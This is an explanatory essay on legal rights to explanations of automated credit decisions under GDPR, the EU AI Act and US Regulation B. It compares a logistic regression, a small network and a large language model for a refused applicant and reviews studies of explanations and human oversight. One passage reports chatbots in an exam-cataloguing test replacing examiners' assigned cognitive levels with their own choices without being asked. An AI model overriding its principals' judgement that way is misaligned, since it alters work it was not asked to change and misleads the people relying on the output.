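Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision affects them significantly. There are exceptions, for example when a contract requires the decision or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, they can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

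The leading ruling on that phrase is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. The agency told her only that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, and the score it showed her suggested that her credit was very good.

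The Court ruled that she has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency actually applied to her data. The agency must provide this explanation however complex the calculation is. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A full record of a network's arithmetic, which is the easiest thing for its owner to produce, therefore doesn't satisfy the duty.

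The Court added that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This helps the owners of large networks, since they can change the data and run the network again without understanding its internal mechanisms. But national courts don't have to accept such an explanation as sufficient, and it must still describe the procedure that the agency actually used.

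The agency had also claimed that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, an earlier ruling, from 2023, widens the scope of Article 22 by treating a credit score itself as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it.

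### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, and the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists credit scoring among them. Three of the Act's articles are most relevant to explaining high-stakes decisions.

- Article 13 is about the system. The European Commission's *Article 13*, a consolidated text, requires instructions that tell the deployer (here, the lender) how accurate the system is and what could reduce its accuracy. They must also cover any technical means of explaining its output, but only "where applicable".
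- Article 14 is about human oversight. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists it among the duties of a system's provider, who has to design the system so that people can oversee it.
- Article 86 is about the single decision. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, the applicant can ask the lender to explain the role the system played and the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 covers any decision made on the basis of a system's output, including when a loan officer reads the score and then refuses the loan, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

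The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, along with Articles 13 and 14, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. It didn't postpone Article 86, the right to an explanation. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* says this right applies from 2 August 2026, which is also the default date in the amended timetable reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. The right therefore seems to be in force already, but the rules that determine which systems it covers are not, so it's unclear whether an applicant could use it before December 2027.

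Some systems may be exempt for longer, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is covered only if its design later changes significantly. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), developers can also keep selling further copies of the same unchanged model. A bank that introduces a credit model in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could stay outside these rules indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities, such as welfare offices, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

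### Adverse-action notices in the United States

In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or to tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The regulation doesn't require a description of the model or human review.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2022 that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender has to check whether any particular one is still in effect. The duty to give reasons doesn't depend on that guidance, because it is in the regulation itself.

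| Rule | Reason for one decision | Description of the system | Human oversight | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15 | yes | yes, in outline | no | already applies |
| GDPR Article 22 | no | no | yes, on request | already applies |
| AI Act Article 13 | no | yes, for the lender | describes the measures | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act Article 14 | no | no | yes | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act Article 86 | yes | only the system's role | no | 2 August 2026, but see above |
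| Regulation B | yes | no | no | already applies |

### A refused loan under three models

Suppose a lender could use any of three models. The first is a logistic regression with 20 inputs, which estimates the probability of repayment as

probability = σ(z), where z = c + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

Here σ is the S-shaped function from the forecasting formula, the x's are the applicant's details, and the weights w and the constant c come from past loans. The second is a small neural network that takes the same 20 inputs and has 50 hidden units and 1,101 parameters. The third is a large language model that reads the application as text.

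The lender approves applicants with a z of at least 2.2, which corresponds to a 90% chance of repayment. This applicant's z is 1.8, or 86%, so the lender refuses her. She makes five requests.

| Request | Logistic regression | Small network | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the decision | same result, even after refitting | same result until retraining | may differ between runs |
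| Name the main reasons | exact, but depends on the comparison | also depends on the method | written reasons may omit the real ones |
| Say what would reverse it | simple arithmetic | quick search | possible for a few chosen changes |
| Identify the data behind it | possible for every past loan | possible, but retraining is noisy | not feasible for pre-training data |
| Say how often it is wrong | needs outcomes for refused applicants | the same | the same, plus a new test after every update |

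**Repeating the decision.** The regression gives 1.8 every time. If no input duplicates another, its loss has a single minimum, so refitting it to the same loans also gives the same weights. The small network gives the same score each time too, but retraining it with a new seed can change that score. A language model on a shared server can give different answers to the same input, though a lender that controls the weights and the serving software can prevent this. Scale matters here mainly because few lenders can run the largest models themselves.

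Each input to the regression contributes its weight times its value, so to name the main reasons for a decision, the lender only has to choose whom to compare the applicant with. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts a comparison with all applicants or with those who barely passed. In this example, the average z is 3.0 for all applicants and 2.2 for those who barely passed.

| Input | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who just passed |
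|---|---|---|
| Debt | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| Missed payments | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Income | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| The other 17 inputs | 0 | 0 |
| Total difference | −1.2 | −0.4 |

Her main problem is debt in the first comparison and missed payments in the second. Both answers are correct, so even the simplest of the three models has no single main reason for its output. For the small network, the explanation also depends on the choice of attribution method, since different methods give different results for the same output. The language model can write fluent reasons, but they may leave out what actually influenced it.

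If every £1,000 of debt lowers z by 0.1, the applicant needs £4,000 less debt to reverse the decision. The small network has no such formula, but the lender can search for changes that would reverse it. Testing every pair of inputs, with 100 values for each input, takes 1.9 million runs, which a laptop can do in a few seconds.

If an application is 500 tokens long, the same search with the largest Llama 3 model would take about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, or nine days on hardware that does 10¹⁵ operations per second. Changing one input at a time takes only 2,000 runs, or about 14 minutes, so the lender can still answer simple versions of the question for a large model. But the lender may have to repeat each run several times, and the wording of the application can also change the result.

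None of the three models shows whether the applicant can make the change. If savings are also an input, repaying £4,000 from her savings may not raise her score enough.

**Identifying the data.** If fitting the regression takes a tenth of a second, the lender can refit it 100,000 times, leaving out a different past loan each time, in under three hours. It would almost certainly find that no single loan changes her result. For the small network, random variation between training runs could hide such a small effect. For the language model, the search is infeasible. None of the laws above clearly requires the lender to identify the data behind a decision, and past borrowers also have privacy rights.

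The error rate for such decisions depends on what counts as a mistake. If the 86% estimate is right, 86 of every 100 refused applicants like her would have repaid, and each of those refusals could be counted as a mistake. But the refusals still follow the lender's policy, because 14 defaults may cost more than 86 good loans earn, so none of them is a mistake if the word means a departure from that policy.

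The lender also can't check the 86% from its own records, because people it refused never had a loan to repay. To check it, the lender would have to lend to some of them at random. With 1,000 such loans, it could measure the repayment rate to within about 2 percentage points. If only 40 of those borrowers resembled her, the margin of error for people like her would be about 11 points. This limit comes from the data and is the same for all three models.

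### Do explanations lose more as models grow?

*Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (Sarkar, 2022) gives a general reason to expect larger models to be harder to explain. People can take in only so much information, so an explanation can't keep growing with the model. As models get larger, their explanations have to leave out more detail.

This applies to explanations of how a model works, but much less to the statement that £4,000 less debt would have led to approval, which is as short and complete for a large model as for a small one. The Court's ruling also requires a concise explanation even for a small model, so complying with the law involves some loss of detail.

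Sarkar's point about training data is harder to answer. He calculates that a thousand people working eight hours a day would need nearly four years to read the text used to train GPT-3. By the same method, the text used for the largest Llama 3 model would take them about 127 years. A lender that fits its own regression can read every record it used, so this limit does come from scale. Developers may also withhold the data or delete it.

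### Should the lender use the simpler model?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. An explanation that matched a network in every case would be as complex as the network, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. Rudin also holds that interpretable models are often about as accurate as complex ones when the inputs are a table of meaningful facts, such as income and debt.

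The accuracy claim has to be tested for each task. If the network were 1 percentage point more accurate, it would make 1,000 fewer mistakes per 100,000 applicants, and some of those 1,000 people might prefer a correct decision to a clear explanation. The claim is weakest for text and images, where single words or pixels mean little. But lending decisions usually rely on a table of facts, so a lender that chooses a network over a regression should at least be able to show how much accuracy it gains.

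A lender that receives letters and bank statements could use a language model to fill in the 20 inputs and a regression to make the decision. Anyone could then check each input against the documents. The exam-cataloguing test by Zhang and colleagues involved similar work. In completed runs, the twelve chatbots copied the marks for each question with 100% accuracy, but correctly named the knowledge each question tested only 88.2% of the time. On one question, four chatbots replaced the cognitive level the examiner had assigned ("awareness", "familiarity" or "mastery") with their own choice, without being asked.

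A lender should therefore expect a stated salary to be identified more reliably than a judgement such as "stable employment". Small error rates also add up across inputs, as they do across the tokens of a 20-token answer. If each of 20 inputs is identified with 98% accuracy and errors are independent, all 20 would be right for only 67% of applicants.

### Is complexity the real problem?

Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that link uncertainty, rather than complexity, stops people learning about the world from a model. Link uncertainty is her term for a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to describe.

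Her argument is about deep neural networks, but she starts with a simpler case, Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, which can be run with coins on a checkerboard. A coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind, and the board ends up segregated. Everyone could understand the model, but it didn't explain why real cities were segregated, because nobody had shown that people moved for this reason. Later studies provided limited evidence that they did, which strengthened the link between the model and real cities without changing the model. The programming language used to run the model made no difference to how well it explained segregation.

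The same is true of the lender's regression. Its weights show exactly how it uses debt, but not whether debt causes people to default or merely accompanies something else that does, so a lender with a completely transparent model can still be wrong about why its customers default.

However, the refused applicant is asking about the model, and Sullivan explicitly sets that question aside. She distinguishes understanding how a model works from using it to understand the world, and notes that explanations in machine learning often serve to justify a decision. Opacity can also make the link harder to test. If a network relies on postcodes, someone has to discover this before investigating whether postcodes are legitimately connected to repayment.

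### Testing in place of explanation

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience showed that it was effective. Some people argue that we should likewise be able to use a well-tested model without knowing how it works. The history of science gives this argument some support. Sarkar points out that the theory of epicycles predicted the movements of the planets accurately and came with a satisfying explanation, although it placed the Earth at the centre. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model is right.

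Lenders can't rely on testing as much as drug makers can. A drug trial follows the patients who didn't get the drug as well as those who did, while a lender normally doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. A medicine also stays the same after its trial, but a provider can replace a language model at any time. Tests may also miss rare errors entirely.

Even a perfect test would measure only the model's average performance. It could justify the lender's decision to use the model, but the woman in Austria couldn't learn from it whether the agency had the right data about her. Sarkar accepts that explanation is key where errors have serious consequences, and limits his argument to the many everyday uses where they don't. EU law largely settles the question, since a good error rate doesn't remove the duty to explain.

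### Do explanations help professionals decide?

Human oversight protects people only if the human notices mistakes. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether clinicians notice a model's mistakes in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some clinicians saw only a model's predictions, and others also saw an explanation that highlighted parts of the chest X-ray.

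| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, from 73.0% without the model |
|---|---|
| Normal model, predictions only | +2.9 points |
| Normal model, with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, predictions only | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, with explanations | −9.1 points |

The researchers had deliberately biased one version of the model, for example to overdiagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, a difference that could be due to chance. They should have been most useful here, because they could have shown clinicians that the model was relying on the wrong things. The model was an image classifier, so explanations can fail this way even without a large language model.

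Language models can explain themselves in words, but that may not help much either. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases and let half of them consult GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% for their reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who could consult it had access to better answers and often didn't use them. GPT-4 is several generations old, and doctors may have become better at using such tools. But a more accurate model wouldn't necessarily solve this, because doctors would still have to recognise when it is right or wrong.
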